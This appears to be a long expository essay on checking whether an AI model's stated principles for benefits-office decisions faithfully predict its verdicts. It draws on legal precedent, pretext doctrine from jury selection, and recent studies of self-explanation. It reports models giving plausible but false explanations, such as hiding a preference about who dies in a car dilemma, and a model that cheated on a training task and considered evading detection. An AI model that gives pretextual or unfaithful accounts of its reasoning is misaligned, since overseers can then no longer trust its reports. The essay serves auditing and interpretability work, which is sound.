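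Rawls also excluded judgments that people had reached by consciously applying the principles, because using those judgments to test the principles would be circular. The same problem arises if the office pastes the stated principle into the model's instructions. If the model then follows the principle, this shows that it can follow instructions, not that it was using the principle before.

His standard is too weak for the office in one respect. An explication only has to reproduce the judgments, not describe what causes them, but the cause matters to an office that wants to predict verdicts on next year's files. "Excuse lateness for remote postcodes with short delays" might reproduce all of this year's verdicts and then stop matching them when the post speeds up, if the model has started to use delivery dates that the office added to its files.

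### Exceptions that narrow a rule without undoing it

No one can foresee every case, so the model will sometimes depart from a principle it stated properly. Suppose it states that it excuses lateness when the notice came late, then refuses a town applicant who received late notice but applied three weeks after the deadline. When asked about the refusal, it adds "unless the delay is more than ten days". This addition may explain the original principle more fully, or it may replace it with a different one.

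Courts in common-law countries face this problem when a rule from an earlier case seems wrong for a new one. They often "distinguish" the earlier case by pointing out a difference that justifies narrowing its rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that the later court may only add restrictions to the rule, and that the narrower rule must still give the same result in the case that introduced the original rule and in any later case that relied on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* likewise states that a court may not narrow a ruling in a way that implies the earlier case was wrongly decided.

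The exception for delays of more than ten days meets both conditions. It only takes cases away from the rule, and the original village applicant, who was five days late, still succeeds. Two other amendments would not pass:

- "I excuse applicants who live in villages" breaks the first condition, because it brings in villagers whose notices came on time.
- "Unless the delay is more than three days" breaks the second, because the village applicant would now lose.

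Raz's conditions put no limit on how often a court may narrow a rule. A model could satisfy them by adding an exception after each failed prediction, until the exceptions amounted to a list of files. The bit count guards against this because each new clause must save more bits than it takes to state.

### Which factors outweigh which

Raz's conditions concern the wording of a rule. The philosopher John Horty developed a different account, the reason model, in which an earlier decision binds later ones through the priorities it sets among reasons. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) uses this model to explain classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. It represents a decided case as a triple:

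c = (s, X, x)

Here s is the set of factors in the case, each favouring one side, and x is the outcome. X is the reason, a set of factors favouring the winner that the judge considers strong enough to outweigh every opposing factor in the case. The decision therefore ranks X above the losing side's factors. A later decision is acceptable if it doesn't reverse any ranking that earlier decisions set.

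Let two factors favour excusing a delay: N for a late notice and I for illness. Let two favour refusal: W for an earlier warning and L for a delay of more than ten days. The model has decided two files and stated its reasons:

| File | For excusing | For refusing | Result | Stated reason | Ranking set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N, I | W | Excused | N | N above W |
| 2 | I | L | Refused | L | L above I |

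A third file has a late notice and an earlier warning, but no illness. The verdict on file 1 doesn't settle it, because that applicant was also ill, so the verdict shows only that N and I together outweigh W. According to the stated reason, however, N was enough by itself. To refuse file 3, the model would have to rank W above N, which reverses the ranking from file 1, so it has to excuse the delay.

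If the AI system had cited both the late notice and the illness in file 1, its reason would have contained every factor in the applicant's favour. Horty's model then reduces to what he called the result model, in which an earlier case decides a new one only if the new one is at least as strong for the same side. Listing every factor in the applicant's favour therefore gives the office no information about the system's priorities beyond what the verdict already showed.

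A fourth file has a late notice (N), an earlier warning (W) and a long delay (L), and the model may either excuse the delay or refuse to. If it excuses the delay because of N, it ranks N above W and L together. If it refuses, its reason must include L, because citing W alone would reverse the ranking from file 1. If it refuses because of L alone, it ranks L above N and must also refuse any later file with only those two factors. Stated as a rule, the model now excuses late notices unless the delay is long, which is one of the amendments that Raz's conditions allow. Horty proved that the two accounts, ranking reasons and amending rules, always permit the same decisions.

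*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), which extends this work, also describes a strict model in which an earlier case binds whenever its reason applies to the new one. Under that model, file 4 has no consistent answer, because file 1 requires the office to excuse a late notice and file 2 requires it to refuse a long delay. The sentence "I excuse lateness when the notice arrived too late to act on" fits either model, because late notice might decide every file in which it occurs or might only outweigh an earlier warning. Telling these apart requires a statement of weight.

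The framework also shows why an unexplained flagged pair is a problem. If postcode is not a factor, the rural and urban files contain exactly the same factors but have opposite results. Whatever reasons the model gives, one verdict implies that the applicant's factors outweigh the opposing ones, and the other implies the reverse. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* includes a small example in which one plaintiff loses despite having a stronger claim than another plaintiff who wins. One precedent then requires a third case to go to the plaintiff, and the other requires it to go to the defendant. An office that leaves a flagged pair unexplained likewise subjects later applicants to conflicting precedents.

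A statement of the distinction removes the contradiction by adding a factor that only one of the files has. Formally, either "lives in a village" or "has poor broadband" would do this. Horty's model can check whether rankings are consistent, but not whether a factor belongs in them. That depends on the purpose of the deadline.

### Features that matter only in some settings

An invariance test resembles a common form of argument in moral philosophy. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes the method as taking two cases, changing one factor while holding the others fixed, and seeing whether this makes a moral difference. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these "contrast arguments". People tend to conclude from them that a factor which makes a difference in one pair of cases makes a difference in all of them. This assumes that each factor adds a fixed amount whatever else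 is present, which Kagan argued need not be true.

Wholes often differ from the sum of their parts outside ethics too. Campbell Brown gives everyday examples in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well can beat a team of brilliant individuals, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish. The view that a feature may count in one setting but not in another is called holism.

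Suppose the model scores the case for excusing a delay with one of these formulas, where E is 1 if the applicant also got the notice by email and 0 if not:

additive: 3N + 2I

holistic: 3N(1 − E) + 2I

In the additive formula, a late notice always adds three points. In the holistic one, it adds three points for people who relied on the post and nothing for people who also had the email. If all of a tester's files happened to include an email, delivery time would make no difference in them, and the tester might wrongly list it as irrelevant. A model that later reacted to delivery time in other files would then look inconsistent when it was not.

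The distinction can still be stated as a general rule if holism is true. If a late notice counts in some files and not in others, the general statement that late notices favour the applicant is false, but it can be corrected by adding the setting. "I ignore slow post if the applicant also got the notice by email" is still a general rule, and its email condition plays the same role as E in the formula.

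Some features need more than this, because they can favour an applicant in one situation and count against the applicant in another. A late notice, for example, may count against an applicant who asked for all mail to be held for a month. In Horty's model, an extra factor in the applicant's favour can never weaken the applicant's case, so a single "late notice" factor cannot cover both situations. The office would have to split it into two factors, one for slow post and one for post that the applicant delayed.

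The reply works as long as a few conditions are enough. A condition that removed ten of the 20 exceptions in the earlier calculation would save about 47 bits, enough to state a condition of about eight words. If every new setting needed its own clause, the statement would grow as fast as the list of verdicts and save nothing. Particularists think that morality in general is like this. An office can use the bit count to test their claim for one model and one kind of decision, by checking whether added conditions continue to save more bits than they take to state.

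### Sentences, ranked lists, edited cases and formal rules

A model can present the same content in several forms. The good answer above is free text, which can hold all six parts, but smooth wording can hide a gap. A ranked list, such as delivery time first, length of delay second and earlier warnings third, is easy to read and compare. But it gives no thresholds and cannot show whether the second and third factors together outweigh the first.

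The model can also give an edited case: "If this notice had taken nine days, I would have excused the town applicant." This is easy to check, but it identifies only one point on the boundary between the two results.

A formal rule marks the whole boundary. If t is the number of days the notice took, d the number of days the application was late, and e is 1 where an email was sent and 0 where it wasn't, the good answer becomes:

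excuse if t ≥ 5 and d ≤ 10 and e = 0

A computer can apply this rule to every file in seconds and list each verdict that departs from it. However, the rule no longer includes the purpose of the deadline or the reason for choosing five days. It also needs a value for t, which the office's files do not contain, so the assumption about postcodes has to be added.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared forms of explanation by how much they helped in predicting a model's answers. They gave three small open models a passage and a question, and collected an explanation of each answer. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then predicted how the small model would answer a different question about the same passage, both with and without the explanation, over 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

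| What the predictor received | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence of the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence with its most influential words picked out | 8 to 9 |
| A short justification written after the answer | 3 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.5 to 2.5 |
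| The most influential words alone | −1 to 0.5 |

The rewritten evidence read better than the plain template that quoted a sentence, but it was far less useful. Single words were no use at all, so ranked lists whose entries are one-word labels such as "postcode" may not be useful either.

The justification written after the answer is the closest of these to what the benefits office asks for, and it improved predictions by only a few points. The comparison is a little unfair, because a reason for one factual answer has little bearing on another question, and nobody asked the models to state a principle that would cover both. The large gain from step-by-step reasoning also came mostly from what the predictor learned about the passage, rather than about how a particular model decides. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, and when Hong and Roth used it to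 predict other models' answers, it still improved predictions by 18 points on average.

The tested models and the task were simple, so the exact figures will not carry over to a benefits office. The ordering still suggests asking for intermediate steps and concrete evidence along with the conclusion. One such step in the good answer is the assumption that a notice takes seven days to reach a remote postcode.

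An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals made by seven systems of fixed rules, including American rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. A model correctly explained that their assets were over the limit. If the family had reduced its assets and applied again, it would have been refused again because of the home.

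In six of the seven systems, fixing one true reason almost never changed the result when several reasons applied. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did little better than chance at spotting this problem, because the reasons were correct. Adding a sentence to the request that asked for every rule that caused the refusal helped all 14 open models that had room to improve. The share of their explanations that identified enough to change the result rose by 14 to 61 percentage points. The leading commercial models already identified enough in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, though they too did worse when there were four or more.

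The benefits office should likewise ask for every ground on which the model would refuse an application despite a late notice. Late notice may fully explain a flagged pair, because the two files are otherwise the same. But it will not predict the verdict on a town applicant who had a late notice and was also three weeks late and had ignored a warning.

Arunkumar V also tested edited cases by asking three small models to tell people what would have to change for approval. More than 80% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but only about one in five led to approval when the researcher applied the change as written. The models were explaining an outside system's decisions, not their own, and larger models would probably do better. Even so, an edited case from a model is a prediction, and the office should test it before passing it to an applicant as advice.

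Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that models' explanations of themselves are often convincing without being faithful. When a language model puts the results of a technical explanation method into words, they recommend restricting the prompt, requiring a fixed structure for the output and adding a step to verify it. A fixed structure would suit the office too, which could give the model a form with a field for each of the six parts. This would make a missing exception or weight obvious and let the office compare 20 sessions field by field. If the feature is the same in all 20 but the threshold ranges from three days to ten, the principle is vague and the office should ask about the threshold again.

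One weakness of a form is that a model will usually write something in every field. To check the answers, the office can ask for the rule in words in one session and for edited cases in another session that does not contain the rule. An official then applies the rule to the edited cases. If the rule excuses a town applicant whose notice took nine days, but the model's edited case has that applicant refused, the two answers cannot both describe how the model decides. The office can find this conflict before it runs any new files.

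## Testing whether the stated principle predicts the model's decisions

If the model excuses lateness when the notice arrived too late to act on, an official who knows this should be able to predict its recommendations on files it hasn't processed yet. The benefits office can test the principle by having officials make these predictions with and without being told the principle.

### Measuring what the principle adds

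The test needs files that played no part in producing the principle. One group of officials reads the principle and the new files, then writes down the verdict they expect from the model on each file. A second group does the same without seeing the principle. The office needs two groups because people cannot forget a principle they have read. It then gives the files to the model without including the principle in the model's instructions.

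Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide a formula for scoring the result. Let A₁ be the share of verdicts that people or models predict correctly with the explanation, and A₀ the share they predict correctly without it. The score divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it misled people. Going from 90% to 95% correct counts the same as going from 50% to 75%, because both halve the number of errors.

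The result depends heavily on which cases the tester picks. Mayne and colleagues recall an example in which a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it compared their weights. A reader still can't predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what the model believes a bill weighs. Similarly, each of the benefits office's new files should state the date the notice arrived, so that the officials don't have to guess how slow the model thinks rural post is.

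### Sixty new files

Suppose the office writes 60 files about different applicants who all applied a few days late. Half have a rural postcode and half an urban one. Within each half, 15 applicants received a posted notice that came late, and 15 received an electronic notice on the day the office issued it. The model excuses the delay in these files:

| | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Late posted notice | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
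| Same-day electronic notice | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The principle predicts that the model will excuse everyone whose notice came late and refuse everyone else. This matches the model's verdict in 26 of the 30 files with late notices and 25 of the 30 with same-day notices, for a total of 51 out of 60, or 85%. With only 60 files, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 92%.

Before it asked the model for a principle, the office knew only that postcode made a difference. The rule "excuse rural, refuse urban" predicts 18 rural verdicts and 17 urban ones, 35 in all. The gain is therefore

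(51 − 35) / (60 − 35) = 16 / 25 = 64%

The two rules make different predictions for only half of the files, those of urban applicants with late notices and rural applicants with same-day notices. The principle correctly predicts the model's decision in 23 of these 30 files, and the postcode rule does so in the other seven. If the rules were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 190.

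The 64% overstates how much the principle helps, because postcode is a weak rule to compare it with. An official might guess that a late notice matters without any help from the model. If the second group of officials, who see the files but not the principle, predicted 45 verdicts correctly, the gain would fall to 6 of the remaining 15, or 40%. If they also predicted 51 correctly, the principle would have added nothing to their predictions, although it might still be true. The office should therefore also report the gain over the second group.

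Random variation also limits the gain. Verdicts changed in 6% of the office's reruns, so even a perfect principle would mispredict two to four of the 60 verdicts. The largest expected gain over the postcode rule is therefore roughly 86% to 93%.

### The postcode gap that remains

Rural applicants are still excused more often than urban ones who received the same kind of notice. The principle predicts the same verdict for both groups, so it cannot explain this gap. The score does not reflect the gap either, because in all four groups the model's more common verdict is the one the principle predicts. A rule that used both postcode and notice would make the same 60 predictions and get the same 51 right. The gap would affect the score only if the officials predicted the share of applicants excused in each group.

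This gap matters because the office originally asked about it. If the model used postcode only as a proxy for slow post, the gap should close once the files state when the notice arrived. In the original 200 pairs, the model excused rural applicants 21 percentage points more often. In the new files, the difference was 13 points for late notices and 20 for same-day ones, an average of 17. The principle may therefore describe a factor that affects the model's decisions without explaining most of the difference in the flagged pairs.

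Sixty files are too few to be sure that postcode has an effect of its own, because a gap at least this wide would appear in about 15% of such tests even if it had none. The same proportions in 120 files would be statistically significant. The office could also run each new file with both postcodes, as it did with the first 200, so that differences between applicants don't affect the comparison.

### Experiments with a known rule

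The office has no record of the model's real rule to compare with the stated one. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, avoided this problem by choosing the rules themselves. In their collection of tasks, ArticulateRules, a model sees 64 short strings of words and numbers labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". It then labels new strings, some of which test the limits of the rule, for example by changing "paris" to "parisian". In a separate task, the model has to state the rule.

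OpenAI's GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for the older GPT-3. These are averages over the three rules each model had applied most accurately, so the averages over all 29 kinds of rule would be lower.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on ten kinds of rule until it labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly, but it could not state any of the rules. They then trained it to state some of the rules and tested it on the others, and its score stayed at zero for seven of the ten. So a model can follow a simple rule reliably and still fail to describe it.

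These models are now obsolete. GPT-4 may have succeeded because it had access to how it was labelling the strings, or because it inferred the rule from the 64 examples, as a human reader could. The benefits model could likewise have inferred its principle from the two files.

### How much recent models' explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon resign, or whom a self-driving car should hit. In most of the tasks, the pairs came from real records and differed in at most two features. Each model answered and explained the first question in a pair, and five other models predicted its answer to the second, with and without seeing the explanation.

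The explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. This is a gain of 11% to 37% by the formula above, so at best the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The benefits model's 64% would be well above any of these averages, which is another reason to suspect that the postcode rule is too easy to beat.

The gain varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

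The model gave a respectable but false explanation for this flagged pair. Its stated principle predicts that the car will go straight on both times, whereas "spare the women" predicts both decisions. A single new case revealed the error, which nobody could have found by reading the first explanation.

The researchers also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up 6% to 9% of the explanations from the leading models and 15% of those from the smallest. Most did not seem to hide social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, changing the person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The explanations were apparently less reliable about how the models used relevant features than about whether they used sensitive ones. In the benefits office, the model's explanation might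 likewise misdescribe how it weighs a long delay even if it is accurate about postcode.

Randomness accounted for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the explanations produced a gain of 36%, while always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced a gain of 78%.

### Comparing the model's principle with an outsider's

A good explanation might help people predict a model's answers whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations still did better, but only slightly:

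| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

An outsider could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The rest is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. Models that reason before answering could get this advantage by consulting their own reasoning, but the Gemma models also had an advantage, and they do not reason before answering.

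The office can copy this control by asking another model and a few officials to propose principles for the same flagged pairs. If one of their principles also predicts 51 of the 60 verdicts, the benefits model's principle is still a useful hypothesis, but the office has no evidence that the principle came from self-knowledge. This matters if the office wants to trust the model's explanations of other pairs without testing them.

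Choosing a larger model may not help. Gains rose with size among the small open models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the commercial ones. They also warn that the score is an average. It can be high even if the explanation is badly wrong for a small group, such as applicants who asked for their mail to be held.

### Changing what the stated reason mentions

Another way to test a reason is to change the fact it cites and see whether the decision changes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* reports a September 2026 test of this kind, in which the candidates are possible answers to a quiz question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was asked which of two films had the director who died later. Its stated reason for ruling out another film on the list was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When the researcher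 added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. It kept its original answer when the researcher instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

Most of the evidence was weaker than this example. In one set of 387 cases, in which three small models chose among four options, supplying the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three when they had six options. The clearest result, which was unrelated to the stated reason, was that the same irrelevant sentence changed more choices when added to the rival the model had named than when added to an option it had not mentioned.

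Given that result, if the benefits office adds "the notice arrived nine days late" to a refused file and the model then excuses the delay, the presence of an extra sentence may have mattered more than what it said. The office should also add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the colour of the envelope, to a copy of the original file.

A clerk could catch some false reasons by reading the file, without rerunning the model. In the quiz study, about 32% of the model's specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

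Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had the models make the changes themselves. Ten open models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to make the smallest edit to the text that would change its own answer, and the researchers gave the edited text back to it. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

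When the model was asked to identify its reasons before making the edit, its edits became smaller and more often changed the words that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The explanations looked better but were less faithful. The benefits office might see the same thing if it asked the model for a well-argued principle first and an edited file second, which is another reason to ask for them in separate sessions.

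### When the wording changes the self-report

A model's account of itself can also change when nothing relevant has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. At each step, the models rated their own strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing their internal state and returning it to normal, though it had no effect on the task.

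After the models used this tool, their strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The effect remained in two of the four models even when they were told to base their ratings only on their progress with the task.

Szeider tested reports of an internal state, not reasons for a decision. The tool's description may have changed that state, and the ratings may have reported it accurately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's stated principles are false, but it suggests a useful check. The benefits office could ask for the principle in some sessions as part of "a review of rural access" and in others as part of "a routine review", with the same files and verdicts. If the model cites slow post only in the first kind of session, the wording of the request is producing the principle.

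### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Researchers have also tried to train models to give better explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) started with small changes to questions. One question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and asks whether Jordan wanted to help or to take the credit. The researchers add the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention that word if the model's answer changes from helping to taking the credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

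Let I be 1 if the added word changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise. The model earns a reward whenever M = I. Across many questions, the correlation between I and M measures how faithful the explanations are. A model that always or never mentioned the added word would score zero.

With this reward, two small open models improved from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on questions kept out of training. The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the models on examples to predict whether a word would change their answer. The models learned to do this but still did not mention the influential words in their explanations. Predicting what affects a decision and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

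The training did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. After training only on inserted words, Llama improved a little at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions did not improve its disclosure of inserted words. Qwen showed no transfer between the two kinds of influence. Training the benefits model to disclose the influence of postcode would therefore not guarantee that it disclosed the influence of an applicant's name.

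The reward also requires less than the office needs, because an explanation could earn it by stating that the applicant's postcode mattered without explaining why. And because the reward depends only on agreement between I and M, a model could earn more of it by no longer reacting to the word. In the benefits office, this would remove the flagged inconsistency instead of explaining it, which the office might welcome if postcode should not matter.

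Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured what happens inside a model, such as which texts activate a particular internal feature, or whether an answer changes when part of the question is missing. They then trained explainer models to predict the results. A copy of the original model generally made a better explainer than a different model, even a larger one.

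Work on this approach began in 2025. A drawback is that training changes the explainer, so when it describes the original model, it is no longer quite describing itself. The benefits office could keep the original model for its decisions and use a trained copy only to answer questions about them. It would still have to test the copy's answers. For a question such as whether the verdict changes without the postcode, it can delete the postcode and run the file again.

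### Checking the principle against internal activity

A model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called activations. If researchers could read these, they could check whether they represent slow post when the model reaches a rural postcode. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, describes a method for turning activations into text.

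The method uses two models, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a description in words. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A description that leaves out important information makes the activation hard to rebuild, so the training favours informative descriptions. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

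In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions suggested it was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the edited description back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something that influenced what the model wrote.

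The method has also helped in real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also describes a model that had cheated on a training task and was thinking about how to avoid detection.

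But the descriptions sometimes contain false details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside examination of the method, points out that the training goal only requires descriptions good enough to rebuild the activations, whether or not they are readable or accurate.

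For the benefits office, a description that mentioned slow post would support the model's principle, and one that mentioned poverty would count against it. The office would need a version of the method trained for its model and access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet usually do not provide. The method may also be too coarse to tell slow post from other rural difficulties. A more convincing test would be to edit "slow post" out of the description, as the researchers did with the rabbit, and check whether the verdict changes.

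In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic now puts more effort into tools that can help with safety soon. As models improve, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Descriptions made from activations can contain false details, so the office should treat them as hypotheses to test on new files.

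### Two rules with the same results

Successful predictions don't prove that the model uses the stated rule. In the 60 files, every late notice came by post and every same-day notice was electronic. The rule "excuse applicants whose notice came by post" therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the model's principle and also gets 51 right. Adding two kinds of file would separate them:

| Notice | Prediction if lateness matters | Prediction if post matters |
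|---|---|---|
| Posted, arrived late | Excuse | Excuse |
| Electronic, arrived the same day | Refuse | Refuse |
| Posted, arrived the next day | Refuse | Excuse |
| Electronic, arrived a week late after a fault | Excuse | Refuse |

Some rule other than the stated one will fit the files, no matter how many the office adds. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that seems to pick out strings containing "lizard". It might instead be picking out strings containing either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a word they made up. A test would reveal this only if it happened to include "zyrpluk". Such a rule is unlikely, so the office should focus on plausible alternatives, including any that the officials or the other model proposed.

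Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar point about language models that explain human choices. Somebody may turn down a gamble because they dislike risk, dislike losses or overlooked the prize. A model could predict the choice correctly and give a plausible reason without having found the real one. Wang therefore wants researchers to say exactly what an explanation is meant to identify, and to compare it with weaker accounts that could pass the same test.

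Sometimes two rules give the same verdict on every possible file, so no file can distinguish them. Suppose one rule excuses lateness if the notice took five days or more to arrive, and another excuses it if the applicant had nine days or fewer left to apply. With a 14-day deadline, these rules are equivalent, because a notice that takes t days to arrive leaves 14 − t days, which is nine or fewer exactly when t is five or more.

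The difference would matter if the office extended the deadline to 28 days. An applicant whose notice took ten days would still have 18 days to apply. The first rule would excuse that applicant for applying late and the second would not. Before changing the deadline, the office would have to retest the model with the new limit in its instructions, even if the stated principle had predicted every earlier verdict.

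## Detecting reasons invented to fit the result

So far the benefits office has treated a wrong principle as a mistake, but it could also be a pretext, an acceptable reason offered to hide the real one. The sentence about late notices would be a pretext if the model favoured villages for some other reason and gave this one because reviewers would approve of it. American courts have looked for pretexts in jury selection since 1986, so they have long experience with a duty to explain a difference on demand.

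### Three steps for a suspicious strike

In most American trials, each side may remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. Lawyers call these removals peremptory strikes. At the trial of James Batson, a black man accused of burglary in Kentucky, the prosecutor used them to remove all four black people from the pool. In *Batson v. Kentucky* the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids prosecutors to strike jurors because of their race, and it created a procedure for detecting such strikes. Justice Kavanaugh restated the procedure in the Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026):

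1. The defence shows grounds for suspicion, for example that the prosecutor has struck nearly every black candidate.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason for each strike that has nothing to do with race.
3. The defence tries to show that the reason is a pretext, and the judge decides in light of all the relevant evidence.

For the benefits office, the invariance test provides the grounds for suspicion, and asking the model for its principle corresponds to the second step.

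The second step is very easy to pass. A Missouri prosecutor said he had struck a black man from a jury because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. A federal appeals court required a plausible reason to think that hair would affect the man's work as a juror. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a Supreme Court majority held that the second step requires only a reason that does not itself involve race, and that the reason need not be "persuasive, or even plausible". The trial judge decides at the third step whether to believe it.

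Justice Stevens dissented. *Batson* had required a reason related to the particular case, and he thought prosecutors could now meet the test by saying that a juror's surname began with S. The majority answered that the appeals court should have asked whether the reason was genuine instead of whether it was reasonable. The answers can differ, because a prosecutor may really distrust beards or may give a sensible reason that is false.

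A language model would always pass a step this lenient, because it can write a neutral reason for anything. The office can avoid some testing by adopting Stevens's stricter version and rejecting any principle unconnected to the purpose of the deadline. But a clear connection does not show that the principle is genuine, since anyone inventing a pretext would choose a principle that sounds relevant.

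### Comparing the struck jurors with those who stayed

Courts found a better test by looking at the jurors prosecutors had kept. At Thomas Miller-El's murder trial in Dallas, prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 eligible black panel members. They said they had struck one of them, Billy Jean Fields, because he would not vote for the death penalty if the defendant could be rehabilitated. But Fields had said he could vote for it either way. When the defence pointed this out, the prosecutor cited the criminal record of Fields's brother instead.

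In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected both explanations. The prosecutors had accepted white panel members who themselves linked the death penalty to whether a criminal could be rehabilitated. Justice Souter wrote that it is evidence of discrimination when a reason for striking a black juror applies just as well to a similar juror of another race who was allowed to serve. He also held that courts must judge a strike by the reasons prosecutors gave at the time, much as they judge agency decisions under the *Chenery* rule.

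Justice Thomas objected that a juror used for comparison has to match the struck juror on every reason the prosecutor gave, not just one. Souter replied that no two people are identical, so requiring exact matches would make the rule useless. Neither problem arises for a flagged pair, because its two files differ in only one respect.

The 60 new files from the prediction test already contain some comparators. The model refused three of the 15 town applicants whose notices came late, although its stated reason for excusing villagers applied to them too. It also refused one villager with a late notice, so the three refusals are only weak evidence of pretext. The four villagers it excused despite same-day notices are harder to explain, because the stated reason did not apply to them.

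*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) added a test of how a prosecutor finds reasons for striking jurors. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders. Over the six trials, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row in Racial Bias*, District Attorney Doug Evans struck 41 of the 42 black candidates he could have struck. At the sixth trial, the prosecution asked the five black candidates it struck a total of 145 questions and the 11 white jurors who served only 12. The Court saw that a prosecutor who questions one group much more closely will find more grounds for removing its members. Each ground may be true, but the prosecutor hasn't checked whether it also applies to the other candidates.

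A model that writes out its reasoning can do something similar. The office can compare how many problems the model raises with the urban and rural versions of each file. If the model lists more defects for the urban applicant, although the files are otherwise the same, the defect it cites for a refusal may be accurate and still be a pretext.

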